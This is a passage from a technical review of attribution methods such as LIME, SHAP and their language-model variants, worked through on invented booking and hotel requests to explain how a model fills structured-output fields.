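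Walker and Ewetz also ran deletion tests, which remove the highest-scoring prompt sentences first and track how far the probability of the original output falls. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, by an average of 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on the other two tasks. This is good evidence that the graph finds prompt sentences that scores computed without it miss, but weaker evidence about total effects, because the tests score the original output rather than new ones. They did not try LIME or SHAP.

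*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) adds up direct and indirect paths in a similar way for models that reason about images and text.

### Longer chains in tool conversations

A value in a tool call may have passed through many earlier messages. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer that travel insurance will give a full refund. The claim depends on an earlier message in which the agent worked out that the customer was eligible. The agent based that message on the customer's stated health reason and on an insurance field in a tool result, which it had found by starting from the customer's user ID. Scoring the whole conversation once gave the highest score to the latest tool result, which confirmed the cancellation but contained nothing about insurance.

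Tokengeist instead scores the conversation repeatedly, explaining each of the highest-scoring earlier messages in the same way until it reaches something the user or the system prompt supplied. If it reaches a tool result, it continues from the call that requested that result. On customer-service conversations from TauBench, the share of original sources it found rose from 18% to 87%, averaged over four models and two attention-based scoring methods.

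Many of the explained passages were IDs, dates and amounts, so this task is closer to slot filling than the arithmetic problems are. But language models produced the reference answers and people checked samples, so the results measure agreement with a plausible account of where the information came from, not with what the model relied on. GPT-4.1 generated the TauBench conversations, but smaller open models supplied the attribution scores.

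### The order of the fields

Only text that comes before a field can influence it, so the order of the fields determines which fields can pass influence on to others. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) announced that Gemini models would write fields in the order of the schema. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Structured output JSON reorder in playground* quotes the same rule from OpenAI's documentation. The developer who writes the schema therefore chooses the order, perhaps without thinking about it.

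If the schema put the currency before the city, there would be no city in the text to hold fixed when scoring "EUR", so the direct and total effects of "Paris" on the currency would be the same. An error in the city could no longer cause one in the currency, but a wrong currency could now influence the city.

Order matters most for fields that contain reasons. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, in its JSON mode, put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every response on one task. The written reason therefore could not have influenced the answer, however well the reason seemed to justify it. Google's spam filter example puts the reason before the type of spam.

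The field names are also part of the prefix. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports that rewording the field names alone can substantially raise or lower a model's accuracy on mathematical problems. An explanation that scores only the values would not capture this effect.

### Written and hidden reasoning

Reasoning written before a field can change how much the prompt affects that field, as well as the route its influence takes. Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026), in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, asked models to predict whether customers would take actions such as redeeming a coupon. This was a classification task with a yes-or-no answer, which the model gave either immediately or after writing a few sentences of reasoning. In a test that changed only the order, predictions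 made before the reasoning had an AUC of 0.736, compared with 0.649 for those made after it.

The best single predictor in the grocery-coupon prompts was how often the customer had redeemed coupons before. For a model trained to write its reasoning first, the correlation between this rate and the prediction fell from 0.72 without reasoning to 0.31 with it. Only 17% of the written explanations mentioned the rate. For a different model, which had learned to answer first on data from the task itself, the correlation with the main predictor in another set of prompts fell only from 0.739 to 0.720.

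An explanation of a field therefore has to include the reasoning that the model wrote. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) removes each sentence of the question and the reasoning in turn and records the change in log-probability of every later sentence, including the answer. One run of the model covers all the later sentences, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the length of the text. The scores apply to one fixed piece of reasoning. Finding out what the model would have reasoned without a sentence requires generating new text, which takes far more computation.

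Some services hide the model's reasoning. Kraisingkorn and colleagues encountered this with GPT-5.5, which also returned no token probabilities, so they could only compare different orderings of the visible text. Without the reasoning, researchers cannot hold the complete prefix fixed and so cannot measure a direct effect. They can still measure the total effect by counting how often "EUR" appears in repeated outputs with and without "Paris" in the request, but they cannot tell from the counts whether the effect passed through the city field, the hidden reasoning or both.

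## LIME: fitting a simple model around one input

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a prediction by fitting a linear formula to the model's behaviour on altered copies of the input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method for classifiers. It needs only the model's outputs, so anyone who can compute a target score for a field can use it.

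### The algorithm

For an input with d features, LIME works as follows:

1. Draw a random mask z = (z₁, …, z_d), where zⱼ is 1 if feature j stays in the input and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Build the text that matches the mask and compute its target score f(z).
3. Give this sample a weight π(z), which is larger for texts closer to the original.
4. Repeat these steps N times.
5. Fit a linear formula to the N scores and read off its coefficients.

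The fit minimises a weighted sum of squared errors:

$$\min_{w} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi(z^{(i)}) \Big( f(z^{(i)}) - w_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j z_j^{(i)} \Big)^2$$

Here w₀ is the intercept, the formula's prediction when every feature is missing, and wⱼ is the score of feature j. The weights come from a kernel, a function that turns distance into closeness:

$$\pi(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

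D is the distance between the original input x and the altered one, and the width σ sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. To keep the explanation readable, Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most K non-zero coefficients. They select K features with the lasso, a form of regression that sets small coefficients to zero, then refit the formula with only those features.

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe what the standard software did with text at the time. It drew 5,000 samples. For each one it picked a number of words to remove, with every number from 1 to d equally likely, and then picked the words at random. The average sample was therefore missing slightly more than half of its words. If t is the share of words removed, the weight is

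$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where ν is the width under a slightly different convention, with a default of 0.25. A text missing 5% of its words gets a weight of 0.99, one missing half gets 0.50, and one missing nine tenths gets 0.02. So "local" is a loose term here, since a request with half its words gone still counts half as much as the original. The weight also ignores which words are missing. Deleting "my" from the booking request puts the text exactly as far from the original as deleting "Friday".

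Mardaoui and Garreau also prove that, without the limit of K features, LIME's scores for the sum of two functions equal the sum of its scores for each, apart from sampling noise. To get a contrastive explanation of a field, a program can therefore record the log-probabilities of "Friday" and "Thursday" on the same altered requests, run LIME on each, and subtract the scores. With the limit, this property can fail because the lasso may select different words for the two days.

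### The booking request

We can run LIME by hand with the eight invented probabilities for the request "Move my Thursday booking to Friday". Three features (T for "Thursday", M for "Move … to" and F for "Friday") give only eight masks, so we can use each mask once instead of drawing at random. We still have to choose only the weights, and the table compares three choices.

| Weights | F | T | M | Intercept | Fitted probability for the complete request |
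|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all eight masks | 0.7375 | −0.1625 | 0.1375 | 0.0625 | 0.775 |
| Text kernel with width 0.25 | 0.79 | −0.11 | 0.30 | −0.13 | 0.85 |
| Only the complete request and single removals | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.55 | −0.60 | 0.95 |

With equal weights, each coefficient is the average probability of "Friday" when the feature is present minus the average when it is absent. For "Thursday" the averages are 0.3375 and 0.50, which gives −0.1625. Adding the intercept and all three coefficients gives 0.775 for the complete request, well below the model's actual 0.95.

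In the last row, the formula has four numbers to fit four probabilities, so it matches them exactly and its coefficients equal the leave-one-out scores. "Thursday" gets 0.05 because deleting it lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.90. But the formula is useless far from the original input. For "my booking", which is missing all three features, it predicts a probability of −0.60.

"Thursday" therefore counts against "Friday" in the first two rows and in favour of it in the third. Under the text kernel, the coefficient for "Thursday" changes sign at a width between 0.15 and 0.16. The model and the eight probabilities are the same throughout.

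The cause is interaction between the features. Written exactly, with each letter equal to 1 when its feature is present, the eight probabilities are

$$P = 0.10 - 0.10\,T + 0.80\,F - 0.40\,TF + 0.55\,TMF$$

The effect of adding "Thursday" is −0.10 − 0.40F + 0.55MF. It is +0.05 when "Friday" and "Move … to" are both present, but −0.50 when only "Friday" is. A linear formula has no product terms, so it gives "Thursday" a single coefficient for all of these situations, and the sample weights determine which situations influence that coefficient most.

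Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the samples and showing the result to the user. The check is worth doing, but it would give little warning here. The equal-weight formula reproduces 91% of the variation in the eight probabilities, mostly because "Friday" has such a large effect. A good overall fit is little evidence that the score of a minor feature such as "Thursday" is accurate.

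The choice of target score also affects the fit. Squared error gives large changes the most influence, so with log-probabilities the fit can depend mainly on texts for which the value is already very unlikely. The kernel partly offsets this if those texts are also missing the most words.

### Choosing the width

A very narrow kernel gets the complete request right, as the third row of the table shows, but it gives low scores to information that appears twice in the input. In the hotel example, leave-one-out gives the two copies of "Paris" scores of only 0.02 and 0.03 for the currency. LIME with equal weights gives them 0.36 and 0.37, because its samples include texts in which the other copy is already missing.

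Ribeiro and colleagues saw a similar effect in classification. They trained simple review classifiers that used at most ten words for any prediction, so they knew which words an explanation should include. LIME's explanations included more than 90% of them. A procedure that removed words one at a time did much worse on decision trees, where changing a single word often doesn't affect the prediction. These tests used 15,000 samples per explanation and classifiers far simpler than a language model.

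A wide kernel has its own drawback because it mixes in texts very different from the one being explained. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width. In one of their examples, also from classification, the word "came" has a negative score at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat LIME as a family of methods because each combination of masks and kernel defines importance differently. One particular kernel yields Shapley values.

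For generated text, Monteiro Paes and colleagues use C-LIME, a variant that changes only a few features at a time so that every sample stays fairly close to the original. It also sets the number of samples in proportion to the number of features, for example ten per feature, because thousands of calls to a language model would cost too much. They tested it by removing the highest-scoring tokens, up to a fifth of the input, and measuring how far the original output's score fell. For answers drawn from a passage, the task most like filling a field, C-LIME scored 61.2 (higher is better), but leave-one-out, the simplest method, gave most of that benefit with 59.9. The gap was wider for summaries of one set of news articles by Flan-UL2, a larger model, where C-LIME scored 31.7 and leave-one-out 28.3.

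Anyone who uses LIME on a field should run it with at least two or three widths. If a word keeps its sign and its rough position in the ranking, the choice of width matters little for that word. If the sign changes, the word's effect probably depends on other words, and a few direct comparisons will be more informative than any single score. In the booking example, it would be enough to compare the probabilities with and without "Thursday", first with "Move … to" in place and then with "Move … to" removed.

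### Words, phrases and repeated values

The standard text version of LIME treats all occurrences of a word as a single feature and removes them together. This works for a film review, where "good" means much the same each time, but less well for bookings. In "4 nights on Friday for 4 people", the two 4s fill different slots, but LIME would delete both at once and give them a joint score. An explanation of stay = "4" could not then show which 4 the model used. Defining features by their position in the text solves this.

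Single tokens are usually too small to be useful features. Miglani and colleagues point out that removing "Palm" from "Palm Coast" leaves a place name that doesn't exist in Florida, and that a tokeniser may split even an ordinary word such as "spending" in two. Captum therefore lets the user define names, phrases or whole sentences as features. It can also make features, such as a city and its state, change as a unit.

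In a long document, it works well to do the opposite and start with large features, then divide only the important ones. Monteiro Paes and colleagues score whole sentences first and then split a few of them into phrases or words. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) stop at the sentence because they consider it the smallest unit that expresses a complete thought. That may be right for the free text they study, but sentences are too coarse for explaining many fields. The booking request, for example, is a single sentence, so its score would show only that the model needed the request.

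### Deleting or replacing

The program can remove a feature from the input by deleting it or replacing it. Miglani and colleagues recommend replacements that fit the context, such as "Seattle" for "Palm Coast" and "doctor" for "lawyer". These keep the sentence natural, but the score then measures something narrower. Replacing "Thursday" with "Wednesday" tests whether it matters which day the booking is on now, while deleting "Thursday" tests whether it matters that the request names the booking's current day at all. Replacing the day could have no effect even if deleting it has a large one.

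The score also depends on the replacement. If "Friday" becomes "Saturday", the model will almost certainly write the new day, and "Friday" gets nearly all of the credit. If it becomes "next week", the input no longer names a day, and the original value may keep some of its probability. Captum can draw replacements from a list, so the score reflects an average over several alternatives.

### Protecting the instructions and the schema

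A prompt for a tool call contains general instructions, a schema and the markers that separate speakers, as well as the customer's words. If LIME can delete any part of the prompt, many samples will no longer describe the task. The probability of "Friday" might drop because the definition of the day field is missing, which doesn't explain how the model chose between days. These samples also use up the sampling budget, because a schema can easily contain ten times as many words as the request.

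Both Captum and the software from Monteiro Paes and colleagues can keep such text fixed. Captum uses a template with gaps for the features, while the other software leaves parts of the prompt template, and sometimes the question, out of the scoring. But because fixed text gets no score, the scores would not show that a value was copied from the tool description. A sensible compromise is to keep the schema's structure fixed and treat its sample values as features. Replacing a sample "Friday" with "Monday" keeps the tool description valid and would expose any copying.

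### Broken text

Deleting words leaves fragments such as "my Thursday booking Friday". Models are trained mostly on complete sentences, so a model's response to fragments may be a poor guide to how it handled the real request. When deleting "Move … to" lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.40, part of the drop could come from the odd wording rather than the lost information. Fixed-output scoring makes this harder to notice. Given only "Move my booking to", a model that was free to answer would probably ask for the day, but because the call is already fixed, the program records only how likely the model is to guess "Friday".

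*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to fill the gaps instead. The program draws a mask, keeps the unmasked words unchanged, and prompts Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write new words for the rest, producing one text per mask. An earlier method, LLiMe, let a language model paraphrase freely, which could change the vocabulary, grammar and tone at once and made it hard to tell which change had mattered.

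LIME-LLM creates 20 texts for each explanation. For half of them, it instructs a language model to choose words that preserve the classifier's original label. For the other half, it instructs the model to choose words that push the text towards a different label and to avoid synonyms, since replacing "terrible" with "poor" wouldn't change the label. The kernel weights each text by averaging two measures of its similarity to the original, one based on shared words and one on sentence embeddings, so a replacement that changes the meaning lowers the text's weight more than one that doesn't. LIME-LLM then fits the simple model as ordinary LIME does.

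Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on BERT classifiers, using 50 texts each for sentiment, toxic language and grammatical errors. People had marked the words that justified each label. The AUC here is the chance that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one.

| Method | Sentiment | Toxic language | Grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
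| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM's AUC is 34% higher than LIME's on sentiment, 87% higher on toxic language and 135% higher on grammatical errors. The last two gains are large in good part because LIME's AUC was very low. Mihaila and colleagues argue that broken text gives LIME no signal on grammar, but with no signal its AUC would be about 0.5. Its actual AUC was 0.255, which means it consistently ranked the marked words below the others. Reversing its ranking would give 0.745 on grammatical errors and 0.664 on toxic language, both better than LIME-LLM. Something other than noise must explain the low AUCs, perhaps the way the comparison handled positive and negative scores. Mihaila and colleagues also give LIME's default width as 0.75, while Mardaoui and Garreau give 0.25 for text, and the width alone can change a score's sign.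 The 34% gain on sentiment, where LIME performed at about the level of chance, is easier to interpret.

Agreement with people's markings tests plausibility, which Sarpong and Commey warn is easily mistaken for faithfulness in such comparisons. LIME-LLM's design adds to this concern. It tends to mask words already thought to be important, such as strong sentiment words, and the replacements are written by a language model that has its own learned associations with negative text. Both choices could move the scores towards human judgement whatever the classifier did.

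Mihaila and colleagues have not tried the method on generative models or structured outputs, and slots would create another problem. Suppose the mask removes "Friday" and the instructions ask for new words that keep day = "Friday". The writing model can hardly comply without referring to the day again, perhaps as "the day after Thursday". The mask would then mark the information as missing although the text still contains it, so LIME would underestimate the score of the most important word. For a field, it is safer to choose replacements that are certain to remove the original value, such as another weekday, and to check each text before scoring it.

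## SHAP: sharing the score among the parts of the input

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) scores features by their Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced to game theory in the early 1950s as a fair way to divide a group's winnings among players who contributed different amounts. When SHAP explains a field, the players are the features of the input, and the winnings are the target score on the complete input minus the target score when every feature is missing. In the booking example, the model gives day = "Friday" a probability of 0.95 on the complete request and 0.10 when only "my booking" remains, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.85 among "Thursday", "Move … to" and "Friday".

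### Averaging over every order

*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes the calculation in terms of random orders. Features join the input one at a time, and each feature's score is the average change it makes when it joins. Three features can join in six orders. The table uses the eight invented probabilities for the booking request, with T for "Thursday", M for "Move … to" and F for "Friday".

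| Order of joining | Change from T | Change from M | Change from F |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, M, F | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| T, F, M | −0.10 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| M, T, F | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| M, F, T | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| F, T, M | −0.50 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| F, M, T | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Average | −0.117 | 0.183 | 0.783 |

In the second row, "Thursday" lowers the probability from 0.10 to 0.00, "Friday" raises it to 0.40, and "Move … to" raises it to 0.95. Every order starts at 0.10 and ends at 0.95, so the changes in each row add up to 0.85, and so do the averages.

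The usual formula groups together the orders that give the same comparison:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here N is the set of all n features, S is a set of features already in the input, and v(S) is the target score with only those features present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. "Friday" joins first in a third of the orders, last in another third, and after "Thursday" alone or "Move … to" alone in a sixth each:

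$$\phi_F = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.80) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.40) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.80) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.95) = 0.783$$

### Why leave-one-out gives different scores

Leave-one-out gives "Friday" 0.95, "Move … to" 0.55 and "Thursday" 0.05. These add up to 1.55, almost twice the total to be divided, because leave-one-out credits every feature as if it had been added last.

The extra credit comes from interactions between the features. In the exact formula for the eight probabilities, the term 0.55TMF adds probability only when all three features are present. The Shapley value divides this term equally, giving each feature 0.183, while leave-one-out gives each feature the full 0.55 and so counts it three times. Leave-one-out also counts the term −0.40TF twice, while the Shapley value gives half of it to each of the two features. For "Thursday", whose own term is −0.10, the Shapley value is −0.10 − 0.20 + 0.183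 = −0.117, and the leave-one-out score is −0.10 − 0.40 + 0.55 = 0.05.

The negative score means that adding "Thursday" lowers the probability on average over the six orders, mainly because of the confusing request "my Thursday booking Friday". The word's leave-one-out score is positive, so removing it from the full request would also lower the probability. Leave-one-out therefore predicts the effect of a single edit better.

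Shapley values have an advantage over leave-one-out when the input contains the same evidence twice. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested models that return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. This classification task resembles filling a field that has a short list of values. One input was a medical note describing sudden facial droop and slurred speech, and the model gave a probability of 0.987 that the patient needed immediate care. Either symptom was enough, so removing any single word changed the probability by less than 0.01, and leave-one-out ranked "glasses" (the patient wears them for reading) among its top three words. SHAP gave 0.154 to "slurred", 0.128 to "sudden" and 0.105 to "droop".

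SHAP also gave 0.146 to "ambulance", from a sentence about a relative who insisted on calling one. The scores alone can't show whether the word influenced the model or the score is misleading.

Delaunay also ran SHAP on log-odds, since probabilities close to 1 hardly change. Removing one of two redundant cues might lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. On the medical note, this version ranked "droop", "slurred" and "sudden" first. Across the whole study, it did not consistently help on natural text. In tests with planted rules, it was better than SHAP on probabilities at detecting that either of two words was enough, but worse at detecting that the model needed both.

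### The axioms

Game theorists justify the Shapley value by a set of axioms. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) lists four, which together leave the Shapley value as the only possible rule:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the total, here 0.85.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set of other features get the same score.
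- Null player: a feature that never makes a difference gets zero.
- Linearity: the scores for the sum of two target scores are the sums of their separate scores.

When a field's value has several tokens, linearity lets a program explain the log-probability of each token separately and add the results, provided it uses the same masks for all of them.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this result to a family of explanation methods, including LIME, that describe a prediction by a linear formula with one coefficient per feature. They set three conditions. The formula must match the model exactly on the complete input, and it must give no credit to features that the input lacks. It must also be consistent, meaning that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, that feature's score must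 not fall. They proved that only Shapley values meet all three conditions. LIME usually fails the first. For example, its equal-weight formula gave the complete booking request 0.775 instead of 0.95.

They also asked people to divide credit in two small stories. In one, a patient's sickness score is 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, the Shapley value gives each symptom 1, whereas leave-one-out gives each −3. People's answers agreed with SHAP much more than with the other methods in the study. This suggests that the division seems fair to people who know exactly how the score works, but nobody knows exactly how a language model produces its scores.

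The axioms also don't specify how to divide the input into features, and that choice affects the scores. Suppose we split "Move … to" into "Move" and "to", and the extra 0.55 appears only when both words are present. Four features now share the 0.55 equally, so each gets 0.1375. The two words together get 0.275, where the single feature got 0.183, and "Friday" falls from 0.783 to 0.738, although neither the request nor the model has changed.

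### Computing the scores

The number of masks doubles with each added feature, so 20 features have more than a million masks. SHAP programs therefore measure a sample of the masks and estimate the scores from it.

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, uses LIME's regression with different weights. For a mask z that keeps |z| of n features, the weight is

$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}$$

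This weight is infinite for the empty mask and the complete one. In practice, the program makes the linear formula match the model exactly at those two masks, which guarantees that the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for them. With three features, the other six masks all have a weight of 1/3, and the regression returns exactly 0.783, −0.117 and 0.183. Each score is 0.046 higher than LIME's with equal weights, because the formula now matches the model at those two masks.

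The weights differ more when there are more features. With ten features, a mask that removes one feature has 70 times the weight of a mask that removes five. A mask that keeps only one feature has the same weight as a mask that removes only one, whereas LIME's text kernel gives almost no weight to such a short text. Kernel SHAP's results therefore depend heavily on how the model responds to fragments of the input.

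Lundberg and Lee explain the regression by noting that a Shapley value is a difference between averages, and that an average is the least-squares estimate of a set of numbers. This suggests looking for weights that make a least-squares fit reproduce Shapley values. In their tests on decision trees, Kernel SHAP gave more accurate estimates than earlier sampling methods with the same number of model runs.

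Permutation sampling follows the definition more directly. It draws some random orders, adds the features one at a time in each order, and averages the change in score from each feature. Suppose a program draws only the order T, M, F and its reverse. The results are 0.875 for "Friday", −0.025 for "Thursday" and 0 for "Move … to". They add up to exactly 0.85, but "Move … to" wrongly gets no credit. So an exact sum does not show that the program has drawn enough orders.

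The scores can add up exactly even when the linear formula describes the model poorly. For one set of yes-or-no questions about pairs of sentences, Delaunay measured how much of the variation in model output across masks Kernel SHAP's formula captured. The median was about 3% for probabilities and 33% for log-odds. Much of the models' behaviour therefore depended on combinations of words, which individual scores can't describe.

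### Grouping neighbouring words

Partition SHAP reduces the work by arranging the features in a tree, such as a passage divided into sentences and then phrases. It divides the score between the largest groups first, then within each group. Game theorists call the results Owen values. According to SHAP's documentation, with a balanced tree the work of the exact calculation grows with the square of the number of features instead of exponentially.

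The saving comes from skipping every order that would split a group. If "Thursday" and "Move … to" form a group, "Friday" may join before or after both of them but not in between. Four of the six orders remain:

| Grouping | "Thursday" | "Move … to" | "Friday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.117 | 0.183 | 0.783 |
| "Thursday" with "Move … to" | −0.163 | 0.138 | 0.875 |
| "Thursday" with "Friday" | −0.163 | 0.275 | 0.738 |

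The grouping alone doubles the score of "Move … to" between the last two rows. In a real prompt, the tree matters most when the evidence for a value is in several places, such as a date in one message and a correction in another.

SHAP's notebook *Partition explainer* presents this algorithm as the library's default for text and images. If the algorithm reaches its limit on model runs before dividing every group, it gives each undivided group a single score. The notebook describes this as reasonable for a continuous stretch of text. A single score can be too coarse for explaining a field, for example when it covers all of "4 nights on Friday for 4 people".

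### What it means for a word to be absent

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) places 26 explanation methods in one framework. The methods differ in how they remove features, which model behaviour they explain, and how they summarise each feature's influence. Two programs can therefore compute exact Shapley values for the same field and get different results if one deletes words and the other replaces them, because the model may score the same subset of words differently.

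In the next table, we remove "Friday" by replacing it with a different day instead of deleting it. We still delete the other two features. We assume the model never writes "Friday" when the request names another day.

| What takes the place of "Friday" | Score with all features absent | "Thursday" | "Move … to" | "Friday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | −0.117 | 0.183 | 0.783 |
| "Monday" | 0.00 | −0.067 | 0.183 | 0.833 |
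| A day from other requests, 30% of which say "Friday" | 0.27 | −0.114 | 0.211 | 0.583 |

In the last row, the word sometimes comes back when it is supposed to be missing, so it gets less credit.

A single fixed replacement allows v(S) to be computed exactly, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, a 2022 review, notes that the choice of replacement can be somewhat arbitrary. The alternative is to average over many replacements. Sarpong and Commey distinguish a marginal version, which draws replacements without regard to the remaining words, from a conditional version, which draws only text that fits those words. The two versions agree only if the features are statistically independent, which the words of a sentence never are.

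Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using the conditional version, then assume independence to make the calculation practical. SHAP's text component does neither by default. It replaces an absent token with the tokeniser's mask symbol, or with "..." if there is none, and measures only one text per mask. Many left-to-right language models have no mask symbol, so "Friday" would become three dots, which could look as if the customer had trailed off. Delaunay found that inserting a mask symbol made explanations less faithful than deleting words, and attributes this to the symbol's absence from left-to-right models' training data.

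Conditional replacements read more naturally, but they can give credit to the wrong words. In the request "a hotel in Paris near the Eiffel Tower", the most likely replacement for "Paris" is "Paris" itself, so the word gets little credit even if the model relied on it completely. "Eiffel Tower" gets credit for making that replacement likely, even if the model didn't use "Eiffel Tower" at all.

Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, found a related problem in sentiment classification. A BERT model labelled the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. When Lu tested possible rankings of the five words, the most faithful one put "plot" second, after "confusing". SHAP with random or conditional replacements often ranked "plot" wrongly. One reason is that replacements can carry sentiment of their own. Replacing "plot" with "practice" in "plot is fun but brief" raised the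 model's probability of a negative label from 0.03 to 0.51, which makes "plot" appear to add positive sentiment when the difference comes from "practice".

Lu concludes that a good replacement should leave each label about as likely as it would be with no information. That rule is hard to apply to a field, because any weekday put in place of "Friday" is strong evidence for another value, and "some day" might lead the model to leave the field empty. As with LIME, it is better to choose between deletion and a particular replacement based on the question the explanation is meant to answer.

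Deleting part of a structured input can make information false instead of missing. *TabSHAP* (2026), which explains how language models classify rows of a table, gives the example of deleting "5" from "Age: 50", which leaves "Age: 0" in the prompt. TabSHAP therefore removes the field name and its value together. The same approach suits a tool result that a model reads before it fills in an argument.

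### When the answers are random

Shapley's axioms assume that each set of features has one fixed score. Fixed-output scoring normally satisfies this because the same input produces the same probabilities. In Delaunay's tests on a local server, repeated requests returned bit-for-bit identical outputs. But a service that returns only text may give different answers to the same input.

Suppose such a service always returned the most likely day, and each answer scored 1 for "Friday" and 0 for anything else. "Friday" would then get 0.833, "Move … to" 0.333 and "Thursday" −0.167. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* warns that this gives rougher explanations, because only changes in the most likely output affect the score. For example, the rise from 0.90 to 0.95 when "Thursday" is added last would not count.

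*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines what happens to the axioms when the service samples its answers. The program uses the result for a text such as "my booking Friday" more than once. Suppose the features join in the order F, M, T. The model first writes "Friday" for this text, so the word "Friday" gets a score of 1. The program then runs the same text again to get a starting point for "Move … to", and this time the model writes "Thursday". When "Move … to" is added, the model writes "Friday", so "Move … to" also gets a score of 1. The scores now add up to 2, although the result only rose from 0 to 1.

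Averaging several answers for each text reduces these errors. The sum is correct on average, but it may be wrong in any single explanation. Naudot and colleagues show that symmetry and the null-player axiom still hold in a limited sense. For the null-player axiom, this means that a word scores zero if all its measured effects are zero. But when answers are random, even a word with no real effect on the model's output will rarely have measured effects of exactly zero.

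The remedy is caching, or storing one answer for each mask and reusing it. Every mask then has a definite score, all the axioms hold again, and the program makes fewer calls. But caching also hides the randomness. In one run out of ten, the stored answer for "my booking Friday" would be a day other than "Friday". If the other answers stayed the same, "Friday" would fall from 0.833 to 0.5, "Move … to" would rise from 0.333 to 0.5, and "Thursday" would go from −0.167 to 0. The scores add up to 1 in both cases, so nothing in the explanation would show that the stored answer was unusual. Naudot and colleagues acknowledge that caching can make a model seem less random than it is. Emptying the cache and repeating the whole explanation a few times would reveal the variation.

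They also study a method that needs less computation, which slides a window along the input. It computes Shapley values for the few neighbouring features inside the window, leaves the features outside it unchanged, and averages each feature's scores over all the windows that contain it. A window of one feature gives leave-one-out scores, and a window as wide as the input gives ordinary Shapley values. A feature that never affects the output still gets a score of zero, but the method doesn't satisfy efficiency or symmetry.

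The paper's counterexample has four features and a window of two. The score is 1 for {a, b} and for {b, c}, 2 for all four features, and 0 for every other set. The paper calculates the window values without the features outside the window, but the algorithm keeps those features in, so the table shows both calculations.

| Feature | Shapley value | Window values in the paper | Window values from the algorithm |
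|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| b | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| c | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| d | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Sum | 2.00 | 1.25 | 3.25 |

The conclusion holds either way. The scores should sum to 2, and a and c play identical roles in the game but get different scores because of their positions in the row. A more practical worry for fields is that a customer may mention "Paris" in two distant messages. One copy then always stays in the input while the window covers the other, so both get scores near zero, as they do with leave-one-out.

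Naudot and colleagues tested the methods on GPT-4.1 mini with prompts that listed 4 to 10 symptoms, each treated as a feature, and asked for the most likely disease. They used sentence embeddings to measure how closely each new answer resembled the original, and compared each method's scores with those of the standard Shapley calculation, which queried the model again every time. The cached version stayed closest to the standard scores as the number of symptoms changed. Leave-one-out fluctuated most, and the method with a window of three was in between. Running time grew exponentially for the standard and cached versions and roughly in proportion to the number of symptoms for the others.

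The cached and standard versions estimate the same quantity, so their agreement mainly shows that the randomness was mild at a temperature of 0.2, which is low enough to keep answers fairly predictable. The experiment is also weak evidence about fields, because its answers were free text compared by embeddings.

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) is an earlier method for services that return only text. It removes parts of the prompt, generates a new response each time, and measures how similar the response's words are to those of the original, giving rarer words more weight. It always tests removing each token on its own, and adds a random sample of other combinations. A token's score is the average similarity when it is present minus the average when it is absent.

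*TabSHAP* notes that this difference is a practical substitute for the exact Shapley value formula. Applied to all eight masks of the booking request, it gives the same scores as LIME with equal weights. These scores add up to 0.7125 instead of 0.85, and measuring more masks would not close that gap.

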